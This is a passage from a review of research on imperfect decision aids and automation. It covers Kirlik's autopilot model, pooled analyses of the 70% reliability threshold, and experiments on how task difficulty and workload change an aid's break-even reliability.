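An operator may also do best by not using the aid at all. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied this with an autopilot. An autopilot does a task rather than advising on it, so it is not a decision aid in the sense used here, but the argument is about the time any aid takes to use.

In his experiment, people flew a simulated scout helicopter over a partly forested area and searched for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. If they typed while flying by hand, the scout coasted to a stop. The autopilot could keep it moving, but only at 75% of its top speed, and it used more fuel. The designers expected people working alone to switch the autopilot on before typing and fly by hand the rest of the time.

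None of the five people who worked alone turned on the autopilot specifically for typing. Two used it almost all the time, and one almost always flew by hand. The other two used both, but they were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times. Setting up the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and typing took 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the typing was urgent, because a delay could mean losing a friendly helicopter.

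Kirlik built a model to find out what the best strategy would have been. The pilot is flying either by hand or on autopilot, and either has something to type or doesn't. In each of these four states, she chooses which way to fly. She earns 1 point per second on autopilot. Flying by hand, she earns M points per second, but only when she isn't typing. While she sets up the autopilot she earns nothing, and if she has something to type, she loses P points for every second of delay. In his main calculations, typing took 10 seconds on average, the gap before the next typing session was 40 seconds, and switching the autopilot off took 1 second. He varied M, P and the set-up time, S.

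With these values, the average number of points per second is:

- always on autopilot: 1
- always by hand: 40M ÷ 50
- autopilot only for typing: (40M + 10 − P × S) ÷ (51 + S)

In the last formula, one full cycle lasts 51 + S seconds, made up of 40 seconds of flying by hand, S of set-up, 10 of typing and 1 to switch off. The table shows results for a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot, so M is 1.4.

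| Strategy | Set-up 1 s, delay costs nothing | Set-up 8 s, delay costs nothing | Set-up 1 s, delay costs 5 points per second | Set-up 8 s, delay costs 5 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on autopilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always by hand | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Autopilot only for typing | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.44 |

The designers' strategy is best when set-up takes 1 second. At 8 seconds, about the average in the experiment, it does no better than flying by hand, even if there is no penalty for delay. If the typing is urgent, it is by far the worst strategy. Kirlik concluded that the three people who stuck to one way of flying may have been right. He suspected that the other two flew by hand when they needed precision, because they couldn't mark a destination exactly enough on the map for the autopilot.

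The same formulas give the autopilot's break-even point, as a percentage of how well the pilot flies. Without any typing, the break-even point is 100%, because the autopilot would have to fly as well as she does. With 10 seconds of typing in every 50, she could fly by hand only 80% of the time, so an autopilot left on all the time breaks even at 80%. If she turns it on only for typing and delay does no harm, it breaks even at 16% with a 1-second set-up and at 72% with an 8-second one. If set-up takes more than 9 seconds, the figure passes 80%, and she would do better to leave the autopilot either on or off all the time. The second task therefore lowers the break-even point, but the time it takes to use the aid limits how far it falls.

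A diagnostic program takes time to set up if its user must type in the findings first, unlike an alarm that sounds by itself. Checking any aid's advice also uses up time, which matters when time is short. Kirlik argues more generally in the 1993 journal version that the work of managing automation can outweigh its benefits.

Kirlik couldn't measure the model's penalty for delay and treated it as a rough ranking of urgency. He claimed that experienced operators tend to adapt towards the best strategy, not that they work it out as the model does. Five people are too few to test whether operators adapt in this way. He argued that running such a model before building the autopilot would almost certainly have led to a better design. At the highest penalty he tried, the intended strategy was best only if set-up took a second or less.

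## What the pooled studies show about thresholds and workload

In theory, a second task can raise or lower the break-even point, where an aid's benefit turns into harm. One experiment with one or two aids gives little evidence of where that point lies. Researchers have therefore pooled the results of many experiments, and the usual figure of 70% comes from one such analysis.

### How Wickens and Dixon arrived at 70%

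Wickens and Dixon (2007) published the analysis as *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*. They included an experiment only if it met four conditions:

- The user could see all the raw information that the aid had.
- The experiment had a condition without the aid, and at least one with an aid that made mistakes.
- The write-up gave enough detail to work out the aid's reliability.
- The users had seen the aid make mistakes in training, or at least knew that it would make some.

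The last condition matters because someone who thinks a 65% reliable aid is perfect will follow it far too often, and the aid will look worse than it would with an informed user.

Wickens and Dixon count 20 studies in their abstract, while Rein and colleagues, who later redid the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, count 16. These studies supplied 35 comparisons with an unaided baseline, most of them for performance on the aided task and some for performance on a concurrent task.

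Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison based on statistical significance. A difference is significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the aid had no effect.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Significantly better than with another aid that was itself significantly better than no aid |
| 1 | Significantly better than no aid |
| 0 | No significant difference |
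| −1 | Significantly worse than no aid |
| −2 | Significantly worse than with another aid that was itself significantly worse than no aid |

If people did worse with an aid that was 80% reliable than with none, and worse still with one that was 60% reliable, the 80% aid scored −1 and the 60% aid scored −2. Few comparisons scored 2 or −2.

They then fitted a straight line to the 35 scores against reliability. The line sloped upward and crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

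The 70% figure is therefore the reliability at which significant gains and significant losses cancel out, which is a rougher measure than the reliability at which the aid adds nothing. A score of zero can mean that the aid made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. In the table that Rein and colleagues compiled, student pilots looking for air traffic conflicts gained 1.06 standard deviations on one measure from an aid that was right 83% of the time, but the result was not significant and would score 0. People in a simple detection task gained only 0.43 from a 95% reliable aid, but that result was significant and would score 1.

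The line also combines aided and concurrent tasks. An aid can have a different break-even point for each, so the 70% figure is some average of the two.

Later researchers have nonetheless treated the figure as a general rule. Wickens and Colcombe cite the same review for their threshold of about 75%. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) used a 60% reliable aid in one phase of its experiment because that was below "the standard 70% threshold". In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults with an AI system that was right 70% of the time. When the system gave its judgements without explanations, they made about as many errors as they did working alone, which fits the rule. When it also explained its judgements, they made fewer errors than in either of those conditions.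 The reliability an aid needs to be useful can evidently depend on how it presents its advice.

### A steeper slope and a moved break-even point

Wickens and Dixon also found that performance depended more strongly on the aid's reliability when workload was high. They took this to mean that busy people were choosing to depend on the imperfect aid to save their resources for the concurrent tasks. They compared depending on an aid that is worse than one's own judgement to hanging on to a concrete life preserver, a comparison that *Transparent systems, opaque results* repeats.

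One could easily take this finding to mean that workload moves the break-even point, but it doesn't follow. Suppose that the benefit of an aid is a straight line:

benefit = a × (r − r₀)

Here r is the aid's reliability, r₀ is the break-even reliability, and a is the slope, or how many points of performance each extra point of reliability adds. If a doubles, an aid above r₀ helps twice as much and one below it hurts twice as much, but the benefit at r₀ is still zero. The invented figures below compare a steeper slope with a lower break-even point.

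| Reliability of the aid | Low workload (a = 0.5, r₀ = 70%) | High workload, steeper slope (a = 1, r₀ = 70%) | High workload, lower break-even point (a = 0.5, r₀ = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| 65% | −2.5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| 80% | +5 | +10 | +10 |
| 90% | +10 | +20 | +15 |

An experimenter who tested only the 80% aid would find that its benefit doubled under load, but could not tell whether load had steepened the slope relating reliability to benefit or lowered the reliability at which the aid breaks even. Testing the 65% aid would distinguish the two, because load would make its small loss bigger if the slope steepened and turn it into a gain if the threshold fell. So if workload changes only the slope, weak aids hurt more under heavy multitasking, contrary to the claim that they help there.

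The user who follows the aid on a share p of cases suggests a possible cause of each change. For her, the slope is p and the break-even point is her unaided accuracy. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone, and follows the aid on 40% of cases when she has time and 80% when she is busy. If being busy doesn't affect her own judgement, an aid that is right 60% of the time lowers her accuracy by 4 percentage points when she has time and by 8 when she is busy. If being busy also lowers her unaided accuracy to 60%, she is equally accurate with or without the aid when she is busy.

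Wickens and Dixon's finding fits a rise in p, because the more people depend on an aid, the more its quality affects their performance. To learn about the break-even point, we also need to know how the extra work affected unaided performance on the aided task.

If their explanation is right, busy people accept the aid's errors to protect a concurrent task. The loss on the aided task would then come with a benefit to the concurrent one, and a regression on scores from both kinds of task can't show whether that benefit outweighs the loss.

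### The 2012 re-analysis

Rein and colleagues needed a standard for judging a conflict-warning tool, and they thought the scoring from −2 to 2 was too crude. They applied Wickens and Dixon's four conditions more strictly. Some of the original studies had no truly comparable baseline, and others compared the baseline only with an average over aids of several reliabilities. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three, which gave them 12 studies and 34 comparisons.

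The pooled analysis used an effect size, Cohen's d, instead of the scores. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores in two conditions divided by the standard deviation. A d of 1 means people with the aid did one standard deviation better on average than people without it, and a negative d means they did worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. Unlike statistical significance, d doesn't depend on how many people took part.

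The line they fitted was

d = 7.11 × r − 4.64

with r written as a fraction. It crosses zero at 4.64 ÷ 7.11, or 65%. Each extra 10 points of reliability adds about 0.7 to d, so the line predicts a loss of 0.37 with a 60% aid and a gain of 1.05 with an 80% one.

Individual results often fell far from the fitted line, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in d. To test how much the break-even point depended on which comparisons were included, the analysis drew a million random sets of 34 from the original comparisons, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to each. The 95% interval for the break-even point ran from 39% to 72%. An aid that is right 39% of the time is worse than guessing on a yes/no judgement where both answers are equally likely, so the data hardly limit how low the break-even point could be. The interval is probably too narrow, because the method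 treats all 34 comparisons as independent, although one study supplied six of them and others supplied three or four each.

Two comparisons from a visual search experiment, with d values of about 6, influenced the line most. Without them, the crossover fell to 62%.

The aid's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of its alerts that were right also failed to reliably predict the benefit. Aids with more false alarms seemed to help less, but removing four extreme comparisons reversed the trend. Neither trend was quite significant. Because a few comparisons can change the result this much, dividing the 34 comparisons into smaller groups calls for caution, including in the division by number of tasks that follows.

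### Comparisons with one task and with several

Rein and colleagues recorded whether the measured task was the only one people had, the primary one among several, or a non-primary one. The table below uses their figures to give the median d at each level of reliability. It combines the primary and non-primary comparisons, since people had other work to do in both cases.

| Reliability of the aid | One task: comparisons | One task: median d | Several tasks: comparisons | Several tasks: median d |
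|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64% | 0 | – | 8 | −0.73 |
| 67–75% | 6 | 1.46 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 78–88% | 6 | 1.15 | 3 | −0.02 |
| 95–98% | 7 | 0.89 | 0 | – |

People with one task did better with the aid in all 19 comparisons. The gain was no larger with the more reliable aids, and a line fitted to these comparisons alone is nearly flat and doesn't reach zero at any possible reliability. The pooled line for all 34 comparisons crosses zero largely because of the eight in the top row, which all come from flight simulations with several tasks. Much of the apparent effect of reliability could be an effect of multitasking, or of something else about those simulations.

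A line fitted to the 15 comparisons with several tasks crosses zero at about 77% reliability, which would be the break-even point. For people with one task, the break-even point would be somewhere below 67%. These estimates contradict the claim that weak aids help under heavy multitasking, but there are good reasons not to take them at face value.

All nine negative values come from two flight simulations by one research group, one with a drone and the other apparently the joystick experiment. Without these two studies, none of the five remaining comparisons with several tasks is negative, so there is no crossover to find. Rein and colleagues make the same point about their whole data set.

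The drone study is still useful because it tested two levels of reliability under similar load. With aids that were 64% reliable, people did worse than with no aid on all four measures, by 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations. With aids that were 80% reliable, they did worse by 0.33 standard deviations on one measure and 0.02 on the other. The differences at 80% are small enough to be chance, so this simulation suggests, but does not establish, a break-even point of around 80% or higher.

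In the joystick experiment, d was −2.23 and −2.37 with an alarm whose only errors were false alarms, and −1.01 and 0.37 with an alarm whose only errors were missed failures. Rein and colleagues estimated the 0.37 from incomplete data. Both alarms were equally reliable, so a single figure for weak aids under load hides differences larger than most of the effects in the rest of the table.

The labels also don't make clear whether the losses fell on the aided task or the concurrent one. All four joystick comparisons are labeled non-primary, although Dixon and colleagues told students to give the two tasks equal priority. Presumably some of the values are for the gauge and some for the joystick. If so, they belong to two different break-even points.

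At 67% reliability, the table has comparisons of both kinds. People doing only an artificial visual search gained 3.23 and 2.89, while certified air traffic controllers with other tasks to do gained 0.07. The line predicts 0.12, which is about right for the controllers and far too low for the searchers. But the two groups differed in more than the number of tasks. Rein and colleagues suggest that aids may help novices more because novices do poorly without help, whereas controllers already do well and have more to lose. The difference in gains could come from expertise, search difficulty, workload, or all of these.

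The table's one hint that weak aids help during multitasking comes from helicopter pilots, who gained 0.97 on one measure from an aid that was right 70% of the time. They gained nothing on the other measure, and neither result was significant.

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley filled the main gap in the pooled set by giving a 60% reliable aid to people with a single task. Participants made yes/no judgements alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signal from noise, and the 60% aid did not. That result is milder than the losses in the flight simulations, but the comparison is loose because an aid that gives a judgement on each case differs from an alarm that sounds on 72 trials out of 80.

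On workload, the pooled data show only that some aids with a reliability of 60–64% did harm in two demanding simulations. They don't support the claim that weak aids help under heavy multitasking, because no comparison in that range shows a significant gain. They don't refute it either, because the harm could have come from the low reliability, the false alarms or the workload, and no study in the set separates the three. Rein and colleagues suggest that the effect of reliability may depend on the number and priority of the tasks, but they leave the question open.

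### Later pooled analyses

More recent work has mostly pooled studies to answer other questions. *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2013) is a human factors conference paper by the same four authors. It presumably reports the same analysis, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation of the 65% figure.

Vaccaro and colleagues published a much broader review in 2024. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes it as a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together, on tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting house prices. The review focused mainly on synergy, in which the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone. That is a much stricter standard than break-even. If a person is right 80% of the time, an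 aid is right 95% of the time and the two together are right 90% of the time, there is no synergy, but the aid has added 10 percentage points to the person's accuracy. An average that counts such a case as a failure can't show when a person would be better off without the aid.

Schuler comes closer to the question of workload by pooling studies of how people's behaviour with an alarm varies with the share of its alerts that are right and the share of its silences that are right. People complied with alerts without checking more often when more of the alerts were right (a slope of 0.74), and relied on silences without checking more often when more of the silences were right (0.89). They checked the raw information less often as either share rose. This drop seemed steeper for silences (−0.90) than for alerts (−0.52), although the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

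A less reliable alarm gives a busy user worse advice and frees less of their attention, so reliability should affect the concurrent task as well as the aided one. That would help explain a steeper slope under load without any change in the break-even point. Schuler pooled rates of behaviour without an unaided baseline, so his slopes can't show how reliable an alarm has to be before the attention it frees is worth more than its errors.

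## Experiments that vary the difficulty of the judgement

The pooled studies could not separate difficulty from workload. A better test gives people a single task, makes some cases harder than others, and compares performance on each kind of case with and without an aid. There is fair evidence that aids help more on hard cases, but very little that a weak enough aid makes people perform worse on easy ones.

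### Sorting shapes with a good aid and a useless one

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, ran two experiments with 36 students each. The students saw one of four shapes at a time and decided whether it was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The two shapes at the ends of the range were easy to sort, and the two in the middle were hard because they looked alike. Neighbouring shapes differed by no more than 0.04 degrees of visual angle in width or height. Students had two seconds to answer and learned after each answer whether it was right.

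On some trials an avatar above the shape suggested an answer. Whichever shape appeared, one avatar was right 82% of the time and the other 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. In Experiment 1, each student had one session with each avatar and one with none. In Experiment 2, trials with each avatar and trials with none were mixed in random order within a session.

In Experiment 1, compared with no aid, the 82% aid raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on hard shapes and lowered it by 0.7 points on easy shapes. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, though the overall pattern differed between hard and easy shapes (p = 0.011). The students answered 0.29 standard deviations more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, and about as fast with the 82% aid as with no aid.

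The effects on accuracy were small because the students rarely took the advice. Averaged over the two aids, accuracy was 8 points higher after right advice than after wrong advice on hard shapes, and 4 points higher on easy ones. If a user follows the aid on a share p of cases and ignores it on the rest, that gap equals p. So the students behaved as if they followed the aid on about 8% of hard shapes and 4% of easy ones. At 8%, even an aid that is 10 points more accurate than its user would add less than 1 point to the user's accuracy.

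Zhang and colleagues also dropped four students from Experiment 1 who got fewer than half of the hard shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong, which they took as a sign that the students weren't engaged. But students who followed the aid on most hard shapes would also score this low, and their results would be particularly informative, since an aid can only help or harm people who use it. The analysis of Experiment 2 included all 36 students, which may be one reason the aid had more effect there.

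In Experiment 2, the 82% aid improved accuracy on hard shapes by 0.63 standard deviations over no aid. On easy shapes, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two aids and no aid. The 50% aid did not significantly lower accuracy on either kind of shape, but it slowed responses by 0.31 standard deviations, while the 82% aid slowed them by 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues say in their discussion of Experiment 2 that reliability had no significant effect on speed or accuracy, but their analysis a few pages earlier found both effects significant (p < 0.001). They may have been thinking of a further analysis, in which they split the aided trials by whether the advice was right and reported effects only of this and of difficulty. If so, the students probably followed both avatars about equally often, and the 82% avatar helped more only because it was right more often. That would make sense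 if the students found it hard to keep track of which avatar was which when the two alternated at random.

In a similar analysis of Experiment 1, students were, oddly, more accurate with the 50% aid than with the 82% aid. The analysis makes the better aid look worse than it was because it gives equal weight to trials with right advice and trials with wrong advice, although that aid was wrong on only 18% of trials.

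### Measuring how fast people get to the right answer

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in a measure called the capacity coefficient, which compares how quickly a person reaches correct answers with and without the aid. They define it as

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid ÷ ln F(t) with the aid

where F(t) is the share of her correct answers that she has given by time t, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after 600 milliseconds she has given 50% of her correct answers when working alone and 60% when she has the aid. The logarithms are −0.69 and −0.51, and C is 1.36. If she has given only 40% with the aid, the logarithm for the aid is −0.92 and C is 0.76.

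A value above 1 ("super capacity") means that the aid speeds her up, and a value below 1 ("limited capacity") means that it slows her down. A value of 1 is the break-even point for speed, where she is as fast with the aid as without it. Confusingly, researchers call this "unlimited capacity".

Yamani and McCarley explained in *Workload Capacity*, an earlier paper on the method, that the method is needed because an average response time mixes the person's influence with the aid's. The capacity coefficient uses the whole spread of response times, so it can detect an aid that speeds up some answers and delays others. For instance, the average curve in Experiment 1 rose above 1 between about 500 and 750 milliseconds, although there was no gain over the whole range of times. Zhang and colleagues saw this on the graph but did not test it.

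The measure leaves out accuracy. Someone who spends an extra tenth of a second reading good advice and gets more answers right scores below 1, even though she is better off if accuracy is what matters.

Over the whole response, the students in Experiment 1 were about as efficient with the aid as without it, except when they got wrong advice on easy shapes, which slowed them down. Aided responses were slightly more efficient on hard shapes than on easy ones (by 0.20 standard deviations). In Experiment 2, wrong advice slowed students on both kinds of shape, and difficulty had no detectable effect on efficiency (p = 0.39).

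Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that aids did not show their benefit on hard tasks in Experiment 2 holds for speed but not for accuracy. The accuracy benefit on hard shapes was clearer in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1. Anyone citing this study for or against the claim about difficulty therefore needs to specify the measure.

### Why two reliabilities don't give a break-even point

The results for the two aids give only a rough estimate of the reliability at which an aid starts to help. On hard shapes in Experiment 1, the 82% aid was about 1 point better than no aid and about 2 points better than the 50% aid, which puts the 50% aid about 1 point below the unaided baseline. A straight line through the two results crosses the baseline at 66%, but because the figures are rounded to whole points, the crossing could be anywhere from 50% to 76%. The same calculation with the standardised differences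 from Experiment 2 gives 57%, or 50% if the 50% aid's insignificant loss was really zero.

The line may not be straight either, because people tend to follow a worse aid less. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time alone, and follows the 82% aid on 20% of cases but the 50% aid on only 5%. The better aid raises her accuracy by 2.4 points and the worse one lowers it by 1 point. A straight line between the two would cross zero at about 59%, but her true break-even reliability is 70%. To avoid this mistake, an experimenter needs several aids in the range where the crossing is likely, roughly 55% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues had none there.

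On easy shapes in Experiment 1, students did slightly worse with either aid than with none, and slightly worse with the 82% aid than with the 50% one. If those differences are real, the break-even reliability on easy shapes was above 82%. The theory predicts this for someone who is right more than 82% of the time alone and sometimes just follows the aid. But each difference is less than 1 point, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points either way.

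The experiments support the view that an 82% reliable aid helps more on hard shapes than on easy ones. They don't show that a weak aid does harm on easy shapes, but they would probably have missed such harm. A student who followed the 50% reliable aid on 4% of easy shapes and was otherwise right 95% of the time would have lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

### Pilots with an 83% reliable alert

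Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007) had found a similar pattern with a more realistic task in *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*. They showed 24 pilots a moving display of their own aircraft and an intruder, and the pilots estimated where and when the two would be closest. A three-level alert indicated roughly how far apart the aircraft would pass, and it was right 83% of the time. If the three levels were equally common, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so 83% is further above chance here than it would be on a yes/no judgement.

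*Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2005), a conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the fullest summary of the results. For the unaided baseline, a second, matched group of pilots saw the same encounters without the alert. About half of the aided pilots depended on the alert and benefited from it, and the others did neither. The benefit appeared only on difficult encounters. The difficulty presumably came from the geometry of the traffic, which is mentioned in the title of the dissertation on which the work seems to rest, Xu's *Effects of Air Traffic Geometry and Conflict Alerting System Reliability* (2004).

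If half of the pilots ignored the alert, an average over all of them understates how much it helped the rest. Rein and colleagues list a large gain for an 83% reliable conflict alert, probably this one, but the gain was not statistically significant. The pilots who ignored the alert may explain why.

The alert improved the pilots' performance when it was right, and Xu and colleagues did not observe any loss when it was wrong. If there really was no loss, the break-even reliability would be zero, and an alert of any reliability would have helped these pilots. The evidence for this is weak, because the pilots would have used the alert differently if it had been wrong more often, and only 17% of the encounters had wrong alerts. A small loss could easily go unnoticed in so few cases, especially when they are divided into easy and difficult ones.

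The alert had a different kind of drawback. It gave advice on how close the aircraft would pass, and pilots who had it estimated that distance better, but they underestimated the time left before the closest point.

### Judging the length of bars

In two experiments in 2018, Yamani and McCarley used a different task, in which people quickly judged whether a vertical bar was short or long. The bar represented an amount of raw material, and people had to accept short bars for production and reject long ones. The bar appeared first, and after a variable delay a colour showed the aid's recommendation. According to Zhang and colleagues, aided processing was more efficient on the easier version of the task, the opposite of what they found in their own first experiment.

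Zinn, Yamani and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data in *Assessment Function Analysis of Human-Automation Team Performance*, and their summary suggests why. People delayed their responses under difficult conditions. Someone who finds the bar hard to judge has good reason to wait for the colour rather than answer straight away, as they could if it were easy. This delay appears as inefficiency in a measure based on response times. In the shape experiments the advice appeared together with the shape, so there was nothing to wait for. Both results may therefore reflect people using the aid more on hard cases.

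Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett (2021), in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, used the same task and found no effect of difficulty. They analysed data from 56 students, who each did 800 practice trials without the aid and then 1,600 trials with and without it. Short bars averaged 2.2 degrees of visual angle in length and long bars 2.8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.15 degrees on the easy version and 0.3 degrees on the hard version. The aid was right 95% of the time on both versions. Long bars made up half of the total for one group and a tenth for the other.

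The table shows the results for the plain display, in which the aid's advice was only the colour of the bar. Each accuracy is the sum of the hits and correct rejections that Kneeland and colleagues list.

| Share of bars that were long | Version | d′ alone | d′ with aid | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid | Seconds alone | Seconds with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Easy | 1.77 | 2.02 | 80% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
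| Half | Hard | 1.71 | 1.94 | 79% | 82% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A tenth | Easy | 1.88 | 2.09 | 92% | 92% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| A tenth | Hard | 1.96 | 2.16 | 92% | 93% | 0.43 | 0.48 |

People working without the aid did about as well on the hard version as on the easy one. Their d′ was 1.71 on the hard version and 1.77 on the easy one when half the bars were long, and slightly higher on the hard version when long bars were rare. Kneeland and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.12 for an effect of difficulty on d′, meaning that the data were about eight times more likely if difficulty made no difference. The experiment therefore can't show whether an aid helps more when difficulty lowers unaided performance.

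The manipulation's failure is puzzling. A person who knew exactly where the boundary between short and long lay would have a d′ of 4 on the easy version and 2 on the hard one, or 98% and 84% correct. (Kneeland and colleagues give 96% and 68% for someone using a line that marked the boundary, but they seem to have counted unusually short short bars and unusually long long bars as mistakes.) People were evidently much less precise, which would narrow the gap between the versions. But if imprecision had lowered d′ to 1.77 on the easy version, it should have lowered d′ to about 1.4 on the hard version, where it was actually 1.71.

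Performance with each display also depended on the order of the conditions. People who began with the hard version were more efficient with whichever display they saw second. This pattern did not appear in people who began with the easy version.

The aid raised d′ by 0.20 to 0.25 and slowed people down in every row. When half the bars were long, it raised accuracy by about 3 points, whereas a student who always copied it would have gained 15. By the same calculation as for the shapes, students followed it in about a fifth of cases. This may be partly because the advice came late. Half of the cues arrived more than 0.47 seconds after the bar, and the students who rarely saw a long bar took an average of 0.43 seconds to answer when working alone. At that pace, they would often have answered before the advice arrived.

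Kneeland and colleagues weighed the extra accuracy against the lost time using assessment functions, which score speed and accuracy together. By that measure, when half the bars were long, students did worse with the aid than without it, even though it was 95% reliable. Such an aid would not normally be considered below break-even, and this one was not below it for applications where an extra tenth of a second is harmless.

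### Ceiling effects on easy cases

A ceiling effect occurs when people do so well without help that their scores have little room to rise. A student who sorts 97% of the easy shapes correctly can gain at most 3 percentage points from any aid, while one who sorts 70% of the hard shapes correctly can gain up to 30. When an experiment finds a benefit on hard cases and none on easy ones, the difference is therefore partly due to this limit.

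The finding can still be right, because an aid is less useful on easy cases if they leave nothing to improve. That is one reason theory puts the break-even point higher there. But the finding doesn't show that people use the aid differently on easy cases, since equal improvements in d′ can look very unequal on a percentage scale. In the invented figures below, an aid adds four times as many percentage points on the hard task as on the easy one, but raises d′ by about the same amount on both.

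| Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid | Gain in points | d′ alone | d′ with aid | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 | 3.29 | 3.92 | 0.63 |
| Hard | 65% | 75% | 10 | 0.77 | 1.35 | 0.58 |

Which scale to use depends on the question. Percentage points directly show how many cases the aid puts right, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to install it. d′ or the distance from an ideal user is better for finding out whether people combine the aid's advice with their own judgement more skilfully on hard cases.

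Rare signals can similarly make an aid look useless when judged by accuracy, because most cases have the same answer. In the bottom rows of the table for the bar task, always answering "short" would have been right 90% of the time. The aid raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on the easy version and one point on the hard one, although it raised d′ by about as much as when half the bars were long.

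Someone who is right 95% of the time alone has little room to improve but plenty of room to get worse, so an experiment on easy cases is a reasonable place to look for the harm that weak aids are supposed to do. The harm can appear only if people use the aid, though, and people who find a task easy have little reason to. The 50% avatar might have hurt students who trusted it, but there can't have been many such students once they had seen from the feedback how often it was wrong.

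Response time has no ceiling of the same kind, which is one argument for measuring it. In Experiment 1 with the shapes, wrong advice slowed people on easy cases, while their overall accuracy with the aid hardly changed. Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of this harm. The shape and bar tasks don't show how much it would matter in practice.

### What kind of difficulty

The experiments also made their judgements hard in different ways, as the table shows.

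| Experiment | What made the judgement harder | Measure | Where the aid helped more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Shapes that looked more alike | Accuracy | Hard cases, slightly |
| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Shapes that looked more alike | Speed of correct answers | Hard cases |
| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Shapes that looked more alike | Accuracy | Hard cases |
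| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Shapes that looked more alike | Speed of correct answers | No difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Probably the geometry of the encounter | Estimated miss distance | Hard cases, for half of the pilots |
| Yamani and McCarley, 2018 | A harder judgement of length | Speed | Easy cases |
| Kneeland and colleagues | More varied lengths | d′ and speed | No difference |

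In signal detection theory, two categories become harder to tell apart when their averages move closer together or when the members of each category vary more. Halving the distance between the averages and doubling the spread within each category both halve d′, so an ideal user would gain the same from an aid in either case.

A judgement can be hard because two shapes are nearly identical or because the categories overlap. When the shapes are nearly identical, looking longer or more carefully may settle the matter, so the benefit of an aid has to be compared with that of looking again. When the categories overlap, a bar can be closer to the average of the wrong category, so a person can measure it perfectly and still misclassify it. The judgement is then data-limited, and only an aid with other information can improve it.

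Zhang and Yang (2026), in a conference talk in July, described an experiment that varied the two kinds of difficulty separately. An aid with low accuracy slowed people down with either kind. An aid with high accuracy sped them up, except when the members of each category varied little. This suggests that an accurate aid speeds people up more when even a clear view would leave them uncertain. It is also evidence against treating difficulty as a single quantity that raises or lowers the break-even point, because two tasks with the same unaided accuracy could differ in how much an aid adds. The slowing caused by the low-accuracy aid fits the slower responses in the shape experiments, and again concerns speed rather than accuracy.

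Long searches are a third case, and may explain why even a 67% reliable aid helped so much in the artificial visual search that Rein and colleagues list. If an aid marks a place, a searcher can check it in a moment, so a false alarm wastes little more than a glance. When the aid is right, it may save her looking everywhere else. G is therefore large and L is small, so the break-even reliability should be low. An aid saves no searching when the shape is in the middle of the screen, since she has already found it. Search would be a poor guide to judgements in which checking the advice takes as much effort as making the judgement.

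Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Kneeland and others suggesting that people mostly take in the aid's advice and the evidence one after the other, and switch from trial to trial between relying on one and relying on the other. If so, many participants behave roughly like a user who follows the aid on some cases and ignores it on the rest, and their break-even reliability should track their unaided accuracy quite closely, whatever kind of difficulty lowered it. The 2026 result doesn't fit this account unless the kind of difficulty also changes how often they follow the aid.

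In the shape and bar experiments, the aid was equally reliable on hard and easy cases, which real aids often aren't. The gains on hard cases are therefore probably close to the most one could expect from a real aid with the same overall reliability.

*Leaving money on the table* comes closer than any of these to the design needed to answer the question, because it varied both difficulty and reliability. People fell furthest short of the ideal on its hardest task, but aids didn't necessarily help least there, because someone can gain a lot from an aid and still fall well short of the ideal.

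Zhang and Yang also described a test in which 12 physicians diagnosed osteoporosis from medical images with and without probabilities from an AI system. The physicians' capacity was "unlimited", meaning that the probabilities neither sped up nor slowed down their correct diagnoses. Capacity measures only the speed of correct diagnoses, so a physician who took just as long but got more diagnoses right would have had the same score.

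## Experiments that vary or impose concurrent work

The people who sorted shapes and judged bars had no other task, so an aid could neither free attention for one nor take attention away from one. Researchers at the University of Illinois studied the effect of concurrent tasks using simulated unmanned aircraft. Their results are the main evidence that weak aids harm busy people, but they come mostly from monitoring gauges, which people could do well without help. When these researchers gave a weak aid to busy people who had to make a very hard judgement, the aid helped.

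### Flying, searching and watching the gauges

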